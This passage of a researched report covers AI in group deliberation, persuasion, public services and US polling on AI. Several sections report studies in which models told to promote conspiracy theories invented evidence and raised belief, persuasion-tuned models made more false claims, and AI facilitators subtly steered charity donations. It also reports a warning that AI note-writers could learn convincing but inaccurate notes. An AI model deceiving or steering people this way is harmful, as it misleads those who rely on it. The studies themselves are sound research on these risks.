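Another Google DeepMind team did use real money, though not the participants' own. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people help divide $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time in five-minute live chats, and each member proposed a split before and after each chat. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donations. The first study, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators.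 The second, with 675, compared a facilitator that mostly summarised, one that looked for problems such as hasty agreement, and no facilitator.

AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred it. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make members' contributions more equal. On average, people rated how well they were heard at 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one.

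The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues call this algorithmic steering. The transcripts suggest it happened because the AI kept repeating splits that members had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal look like the natural starting point.

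This part of the analysis was exploratory and can't show which split of the money was fairer. Without an AI, the most talkative member may have steered the group's decision. But people who feel that a neutral chair has included everyone have little reason to check whether it influenced how they split the money.

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict over whether AI helps people agree, but they differ in almost every respect.

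| | Habermas Machine | Charity studies |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between members | None, only private writing | Five minutes of live chat |
| What the AI does | Drafts statements and predicts votes | Summarises, asks questions and prompts people |
| How developers prepared it | Trained it on earlier participants' ratings and rankings | Gave ordinary models written instructions |
| What they compared it with | Human mediators, or reading each other's opinions | The same chat without AI |
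| What counts as agreement | Taking the same side on a political question | Proposing similar splits of the money |
| Room for improvement | Members disagreed at the start of 77% of discussions | Groups typically scored 91 out of 100 after the first chat |

The last row probably matters most, since no facilitator can do much for a group that already agrees. The comparison group matters too, because people in the charity studies could talk to each other without the AI, and that was apparently enough. So AI mediation may help people who disagree and would otherwise only read each other's opinions, while adding little for three strangers who can discuss charities with each other. Neither experiment tested a disagreement nearly as bitter as that of a town divided over a dam.

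### Helping groups find the right answer

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to test whether groups use what their members know. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Ann has six outstanding qualities, but each person knows about a different two of them. Bob has three, which everyone knows about. Each person sees Bob ahead by three to two, although Ann is ahead by six to three overall. Groups often choose Bob, because people spend most of the discussion on what they all already know.

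In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a similar task with three candidates. After each message, a model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. The AI took the highest-scoring action if its score was above 70 out of 100. Some groups had one facilitator that everybody could see, and in others each member had a private one.

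Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the right candidate unanimously. With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 did (57%), whether the facilitator was shared or private. The facilitator never saw the candidates' ratings, so it could not have given the answer away. This also limits the problem of shared errors, because the facilitator did not judge the candidates and so could not pass on a mistaken judgment.

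A group counted as right only if all three members chose the best candidate, and AI made groups much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter rather than from the group understanding more. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of the six privately known facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant improvement, yet they chose just as well as groups with a shared facilitator.

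*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports less encouraging results from an earlier and larger experiment, in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got them to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final decision. The AI facilitator used GPT-4o, an older model than the GPT-5 that Córdova and colleagues used, and the tasks also differed, so it's hard to say why only the later groups chose better. Getting a group to share more information looks easier than getting it to act on that information, which may depend on the details of the task and the facilitator.

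### Sending an AI to deliberate

A facilitator still needs people to turn up, a limit that Hall's proposal for AI delegates would remove. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name that has tried out a version of the proposal. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges its notes to be good enough. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The site then picks a winning statement with a ranked vote like the Habermas Machine's. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them.

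By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions. Low and colleagues first measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.75, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.65. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same four words. Longer notes about a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong. But the pattern suggests that where the notes about a user had gaps, the opinions came from the model instead, so a parliament with thousands of such delegates could have far fewer independent opinions than members.

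The second test compared ten ways of turning opinions into a single statement, with two AI models as judges. The site's own method did best at representing the agents, but its statements were vague. The judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily somebody could act on them, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for statements from a single model told to be specific. One judge found that the specific statement represented the agents better than a plain summary in only 26% of clear cases, while the other found that it did so in 87%. Because the judges disagreed so much, the test provides little evidence about how much representation a group gives up for a practical proposal.

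Finally, the researchers checked whether people correct their agents, and found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Nobody asked users whether they would have said what their agents said, so Habermolt shows that agents can deliberate on people's behalf, but not that they represent those people well.

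Agents may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from the same answer. The agents reached full consensus much more often than the people did, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairest comparisons, and their consensus did not indicate whether they were right. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always did. A council that consulted its residents' agents could therefore wrongly conclude that the residents agreed.

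Adding only a few AI agents to a human group may do less harm. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents repeatedly described the same abstract shape until they settled on shared ways of describing it. When one member in eight was an AI, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups, and the agents mostly adapted to the people's language. Groups with many agents agreed about as strongly, but the researchers count only the agreement in groups with few agents as a human consensus helped by AI.

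### How AI changes people's minds

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory, much as in earlier studies of debunking, and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o misled people just as readily and about as effectively.

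One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Corrections also left people, on average, believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the corrections came immediately, which seldom happens in ordinary life.

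AI can change political opinions in a similar way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do, added less than one percentage point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

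People ought to respond to evidence, but the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% accuracy to 62% when it concentrated on facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that an AI tuned for maximum persuasion would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 6.6 (30%) would be inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6, of which about 0.9 (16%) were inaccurate.

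The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to give more facts runs short of accurate ones and adds false ones.

The same ability can therefore inform or mislead, because people respond to a large supply of relevant-sounding facts and can't check a dozen of them during a conversation. Their impressions of the AI don't protect them from being misled either. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory as about as unbiased as the one that argued against it. They also thought the arguments for the theory were stronger, perhaps because they already half believed it.

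Truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief in it by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the AI argued for it. In a later experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, while no model that argued for a theory raised that share significantly. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe.

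Telling the model to use only accurate arguments also helped. It reduced the rise in belief from about 12 points to 4.6, while debunking worked nearly as well as before. The rise shrank partly because the model refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people with mostly true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Shulman's proposed test of readers' beliefs would detect this, even though fact-checking each sentence separately would not.

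Developers can build such limits into a model. When the researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. A government that wanted to mislead its citizens would presumably choose a different model or train its own. It might not need a very advanced one, because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. They had it write at least 12 versions of each reply and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

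## AI in use by governments, parties and public services

The people in those experiments had little to lose if the AI misled them, but some public bodies already use AI in decisions that put people's homes or lives at risk. The clearest results come from weather forecasting, because forecasters can soon check each forecast against what the storm did.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models in its daily work since June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts that its specialists consult, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told the news agency AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Older models simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers or use statistics about past storms. DeepMind's model learns much more complicated patterns from large datasets and can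 generate 1,000 scenarios for a single storm. A specialist weighs the models' results and issues the official forecast, and state and local officials decide whether to tell people to leave.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, gives outside scores from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. They cover storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. The model predicted the storms' paths better than any other publicly available model in the comparison, and better than the center's official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. Its predictions of storm strength were only about as good as the official forecast's. The best predictions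 of strength came from HCCA, the center's own tool for combining the best models and correcting their biases.

The specialists could see DeepMind's forecast but still issued a less accurate path, on average. This was partly deliberate. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours as new data arrive, and forecasters prefer to move the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is real. They know this makes the track somewhat less accurate, but if a mayor orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again on the same day, people may stop listening. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest average error but shifted erratically, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

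Brown says the specialist has become "more important than ever", because an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's structure. The scores for storm paths don't support his claim about specialists, at least for forecasts several days ahead. Specialists can still do useful work by keeping the forecast steady and deciding which models to trust for a particular storm.

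The public benefit of a hurricane forecast is harder to measure than its error in nautical miles. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) credits the company's model with helping to give Jamaicans extra time to prepare for Melissa, the strongest hurricane on record to hit the island. That is plausible, but the accuracy of a storm-track forecast doesn't show how many people acted sooner.

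### Why trust is easier with hurricanes

The center issues a forecast every six hours, so a ten-day storm produces about 40 of them. Each predicts the storm's position at several later times, and anyone can measure the errors. Forecasting a hurricane's path also doesn't change it, whereas a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it.

Scoring predictions also helps people spot bad models quickly. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model was very good at predicting storms' paths, but so bad at predicting their strength that simple averages of past storms did better. Its developers have since added a correction, which cut the error in strength to a third of what it had been when they tested it on the 2025 storms. If an AI were equally bad at predicting the effects of tax reforms, it might advise a finance ministry for a decade before anyone could prove its predictions were poor.

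Politicians sometimes dispute hurricane forecasts. In September 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and he later displayed an official map on which somebody had used a black marker to extend the storm's possible path into the state. Dorian missed Alabama, which settled the dispute, whereas no event will settle whether a tariff was wise.

### Lead pipes in Flint

Predictions about buried pipes are nearly as easy to check as storm forecasts, because crews can dig the pipes up. After Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River in 2014, the corrosive water drew lead out of old pipes. The city then had to replace the lead pipes that connected houses to the water mains, but its records of their locations were incomplete and sometimes wrong. Jacob Abernethy, Eric Schwartz and colleagues built a machine-learning model that estimated each house's chance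 of having a lead pipe, using facts such as the house's age and location and what crews had already found nearby. The model ranked the addresses, and the city chose where to dig.

According to a 2019 article by Alexis Madrigal in *The Atlantic*, crews dug at 8,833 homes in 2017 and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. A new contractor then stopped using the model, and crews dug across whole neighbourhoods. By mid-December 2018 they had dug at another 10,531 homes and found pipes to replace at only 1,567, or 15%. Some of this drop was inevitable, since crews had already dealt with many of the homes most likely to need new pipes. But crews found nothing to replace at nearly 9,000 homes that year, while other families were still waiting.

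The city did this because people had seen crews dig at a neighbour's house and not at their own, and officials had already told them the water was safe when it wasn't. A low probability from a computer would not have reassured them. In 2019 a court settlement required the city to use a model again to decide where to dig first.

Of the four conditions for AI to improve institutions, only uptake failed in Flint. The model's advice was good, cheap to check and free of obvious ideology, but the city still stopped using it for a year. The model could estimate where the lead was, but it could not estimate the value of showing frightened families the pipes outside their houses.

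### Polis and Taiwan

Other public bodies use software to find out what people want. Polis, an open-source program, asks participants to write short statements and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which removes most of the opportunity to quarrel. The software then sorts them into groups that vote alike, and looks for statements that every group supports. To do this it estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Suppose 80 participants fall into one group and 20 into another:

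| Statement | Agreement in the group of 80 | Agreement in the group of 20 | Agreement overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but Polis ranks B far ahead because both groups lean towards it. Participants who want their statement to rank highly therefore have a reason to write something the other side can accept. This does not require advanced AI, since the grouping uses statistical methods that are decades old.

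Taiwan made Polis famous through vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers and officials set up together. In 2015 vTaiwan took on the dispute over Uber. Participants split into camps for and against the company but agreed on points such as insurance for passengers, and the government later included several of these points in its rules. By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its supporters counted some government action on about 80% of them. That is a broad measure, and nobody knows what the ministries would have done without the consultation. The government never had to follow the results, and it used vTaiwan less after the first few years.

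### Team Mirai and the Seoul assembly

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, uses AI in writing its policies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes the process. A citizen tells a chatbot about a problem, and the chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. If enough people back the proposal, it becomes official, and the party's lawmakers may then submit it to the national legislature.

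Team Mirai won one seat in the upper house in July 2025, then eleven of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote. It still needs other parties' votes to pass anything. The results don't show that AI improves policy, as people may have voted for Anno or against the older parties. Many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, to men. On divisive issues, the party takes no position. It puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. This is sensible for a young party, but it means the method has succeeded mainly where people already largely agreed.

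In South Korea, Euiyoung Kim, a professor at Seoul National University who sits on a presidential council on AI, combined AI with a citizens' assembly on climate policy. The assembly's fifty members were chosen at random from the residents of a Seoul district. Other people could send in their opinions through an online platform, where AI helped them express themselves clearly. The AI then showed which views were widely shared, found answers in the news, and summarised the comments for the members, who did the deliberating themselves.

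This could solve an old problem with such assemblies, that people outside the room have no say. But it also lets the AI determine what the fifty members hear from everyone else. In the charity experiments, AI facilitators seemed to shift money just by choosing which proposals to repeat, and summarizing hundreds of comments involves many more such choices. The foundation describes how the assembly worked but doesn't say whether its members made better decisions, so for now the assembly is evidence only that the design is practical.

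### AI-written Community Notes

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that draft Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. People still decide which notes appear, and an AI's note needs the same support as any other from raters who usually disagree with each other.

A 2025 study by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that after a note appeared on a post, the post got about 46% fewer reposts and about 44% fewer likes than it otherwise would have. But most notes never get enough agreement to appear, and those that do often appear after a false post has spread. AI could help with both problems by writing more notes and writing them sooner.

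*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a 2025 paper co-written by members of X's team, also discusses the risks of the idea. AI writers that learn from ratings might learn to write notes that raters find convincing but that aren't accurate. Requiring approval from both sides protects against notes that favor one side, but much less against confidently worded false notes that neither side has time to check. Too many AI notes could also exhaust the volunteers who rate them.

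### What practitioners expect

In July 2026 about fifty people who build, study or use such tools met in Seoul for a workshop called Supercooperation. At the end they polled themselves using Polis, with 57 participants casting 1,165 votes on 33 statements. They agreed most widely with a prediction that real political incentives will defeat most of today's AI tools for cooperation. The statement they rejected most was that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

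A poll of 57 people at one event can't show that the tools will fail. Some participants study how AI could concentrate power or push people out of institutions, so they were probably more pessimistic than average. Still, many of the others build these tools and have good reason to believe in them. The participants' expectation also fits what happened in Taiwan, where officials could ignore a consultation with few consequences for themselves. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, participants thought AI was most useful in narrow roles, such as helping citizens turn their views into policy analysis, and less useful where people want opposite things.

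### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, which he called the world's first virtual minister, and said that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". If an AI chose the winners of government contracts, that would be delegation, since no official would make the decision.

There is little sign that Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has begun judging public tenders. It started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that it was technically still a chatbot five months after its promotion. An IT expert Shehu interviewed knew of no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, was suing for €1 million because she said she had agreed to play only the chatbot. In August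 2026 the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026). Nobody can measure whether Diella reduces corruption until it has judged some tenders.

Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports measures against eight people in December 2025, including the agency's director. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. As of August nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the tenders in question. But if the accusations are true, they point to a weakness in the plan. Officials who control an AI's data and instructions can rig a tender before the AI receives any bids, for example by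 writing requirements that only one company can meet.

On October 8, 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected an attempt by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the decrees linked to Diella's appointment. The government won mostly on technical grounds, such as the lawmakers' lack of standing to bring the case. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court also said using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. Diella therefore keeps its title but has no power of its own. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* notes that Rama is responsible for its creation and operation.

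### Robodebt

Governments have already delegated decisions to software much simpler than a chatbot, sometimes disastrously. Between 2015 and 2019 Australia ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office only knew what they had earned over a longer period, often a year. The system spread that income evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

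Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She has done nothing wrong and owes nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had none, so her entitlement appears to be

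$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.

The system therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and sends her a bill for $5,850. To avoid paying, she has to prove what she earned, perhaps with payslips several years old.

Officials had compared incomes this way before, but staff had investigated the mismatches, about 20,000 a year. At its height the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

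The arithmetic was only part of the cause. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this averaging might not be legal. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against the practice several times. The department carried on and didn't appeal. An appeal would have led to a public ruling that it had to follow everywhere. The scheme promised large savings, and the people it harmed had little money or influence.

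### How much of this applies to AGI

An AGI would be unlikely to make Robodebt's mistake by accident. Today's models could already explain why a yearly average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and an AI caseworker could ask the student about her job before sending a bill. So the fact that crude software treated people badly is weak evidence that a much more capable system would misunderstand their cases.

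The decision to keep going is more relevant. The department already had accurate advice from its own lawyers and from a tribunal, so an honest AI adviser might only have added another warning for it to ignore. Shulman's proposal to publish the AI's advice looks stronger here, because the legal warning stayed inside the government and the tribunal's early rulings went unpublished. Ministers would have found both much harder to ignore if newspapers had had copies. An AI that simply followed instructions could have pursued more people at less cost and written them more persuasive letters.

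Mistakes may also become harder to challenge. Once somebody explained Robodebt's rule, anyone could see the flaw using basic arithmetic. If an AGI refused someone a benefit after weighing hundreds of facts about their life, they might need their own AI to find the error and a court willing to consider its analysis.

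## Surveys of optimism and pessimism about AI

Flint stopped using a model that worked, partly because frightened residents wanted to see the pipes for themselves. Uptake, the third of the four conditions, therefore depends on people's expectations of AI as well as its abilities. In the United States, worried people far outnumber hopeful ones, while in many poorer countries hope is more common. But the size of these differences depends heavily on whom pollsters ask and how.

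### How questions and samples change the results

Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University ask different questions about AI, and their results look quite different. Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good or more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, and offers no middle answer.

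| Survey | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | No opinion or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 11% |

Quinnipiac's positive share is 25 points higher than Pew's, but its negative share is only 3 points higher. Many people who feel concern and excitement equally may therefore expect AI to do them more good than harm. Feelings also differ from expectations, since somebody can be nervous about an operation and still expect to benefit from it. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of such surveys, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, that people's thoughts, feelings and actions regarding AI can all differ.

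How respondents are chosen affects a survey's results as much as how the questions are worded. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population, for example by writing to randomly selected addresses. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, often for small rewards, and some members click through the questions without reading them. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3% did.

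Careless answers can produce an error of that size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of young adults hold an extreme view, but that 30% of the people in a sample choose "agree" or "disagree" at random. The poll will then show

0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 17%.

If half of young adults held the view, the same careless answers would leave the result at 50%. Opt-in polls are therefore least reliable on rare opinions, which may include the belief that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

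A large sample does not cure this. With 3,488 people chosen at random, as in Pew's June survey, chance alone will usually shift a result by no more than about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,488) ≈ 1.7 percentage points,

or slightly more once researchers weight the answers to match the population. Opt-in pollsters often publish the same kind of margin, but the formula assumes that they drew people at random, which they didn't.

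### Five American surveys

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data, a research publication. He included only surveys that used probability samples. Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four surveys used online panels of randomly recruited members.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | US adults | Result |
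|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expected more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More people were negative than positive |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% the reverse |
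| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

All five surveys found more negative than positive views. They used different wording and answer options, and both phone and web interviews, so no single feature of method is likely to explain the result. The ratio of negative to positive views is much less certain, at almost six to one in Pew's survey but only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

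Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40% a negative one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). For their own lives, the figures were 23% and 31%. The hope that AI will improve institutions concerns its effect on society, where expectations are more pessimistic.

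Concern has grown since Pew first asked about it. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew worded the question slightly differently that year, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but nearly all of the rise came later. Concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

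### Who is worried

That steady total hides large changes by age. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

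*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that concern about AI has risen by 13 points since 2023 among the youngest adults and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. In 2021 the youngest adults were the least worried group, and 25% of them were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% now. It also reports that adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

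Fear of job losses may be part of the reason. The share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. It rose most among people under 30, by 12 points, and their general concern grew by 16 points over the same two years. Among people aged 50 to 64, the expectation of job losses rose by only 3 points and general concern fell by 9. The other two age groups were in between on both measures. This pattern is what one would expect if fear for jobs were driving concern, but four age groups are too few to prove it, and the results for each group are less precise than those for the whole sample.

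Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be concerned about AI, a reversal from a few years ago. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), but by 2025 the parties were level. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap looks wider when pollsters ask how serious the dangers are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September 2026 poll for *The Economist*. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but any careless answers would tend to shrink the gap between parties.

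Voters often adopt the views of party leaders, and President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about it. That could explain why Republicans are now the less worried party, but not why about half of them are still mainly concerned.

Differences by sex, education and income are clearer in international surveys than in the newest American ones. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports on a Pew survey of 25 countries in which women, older people and people with less education expressed more concern, while men and highly educated people were more often excited. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Younger people, university graduates and people on high incomes were more likely to use, trust and accept AI,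 and those on high incomes also reported more benefits.

People can trust AI and still expect to lose their jobs to it. In *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, da Costa describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans. Half of college graduates regularly used AI tools, yet graduates worried most about losing work to AI. Many graduates do the kind of work AI is best at, so they have reason both to use it and to fear it.

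### Whether using AI makes people more hopeful

People who spend more time online tend to worry less about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found the widest gap in Greece, where 52% of people who went online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to be mainly excited.

Enthusiasts may be quicker to try AI, so comparing users with non-users may not show whether using it makes people less concerned. Changes over time are a better test, and in the United States concern has not fallen as use has grown. The share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI went from 51% to 52%. Concern rose fastest among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots. They are as likely to say that chatbots hurt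 their creativity as that chatbots help it.

Concern might have risen further if fewer people had tried AI. Still, companies and governments that expect the public to become more supportive of AI as it becomes familiar have little American evidence for this.

### Concern about human extinction

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In all, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

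The 73% who are concerned don't necessarily expect AI to kill everyone. A parent can be very concerned about an operation that goes wrong once in a thousand times, because so much is at stake. The words "could potentially" also cover small chances, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly give the same answer as someone who puts it at 90%.

Another September poll came closer to measuring likelihood. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for *Politico* how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The share was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters.

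Even these answers are hard to turn into probabilities, because one person's "moderate" risk may be 5% and another's 40%. The poll was also online, so if Public First used an opt-in panel, careless answers may have inflated the 17%. The question also said "eventually", and a danger is easier to call likely when it has no deadline. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods in 2023, it estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

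Public estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When people answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as odds, with examples of other rare events for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Most people have probably never settled on a probability of extinction, so their answers depend largely on the format. Polls can show that many Americans take the danger seriously, but they can't show how likely people think it is.

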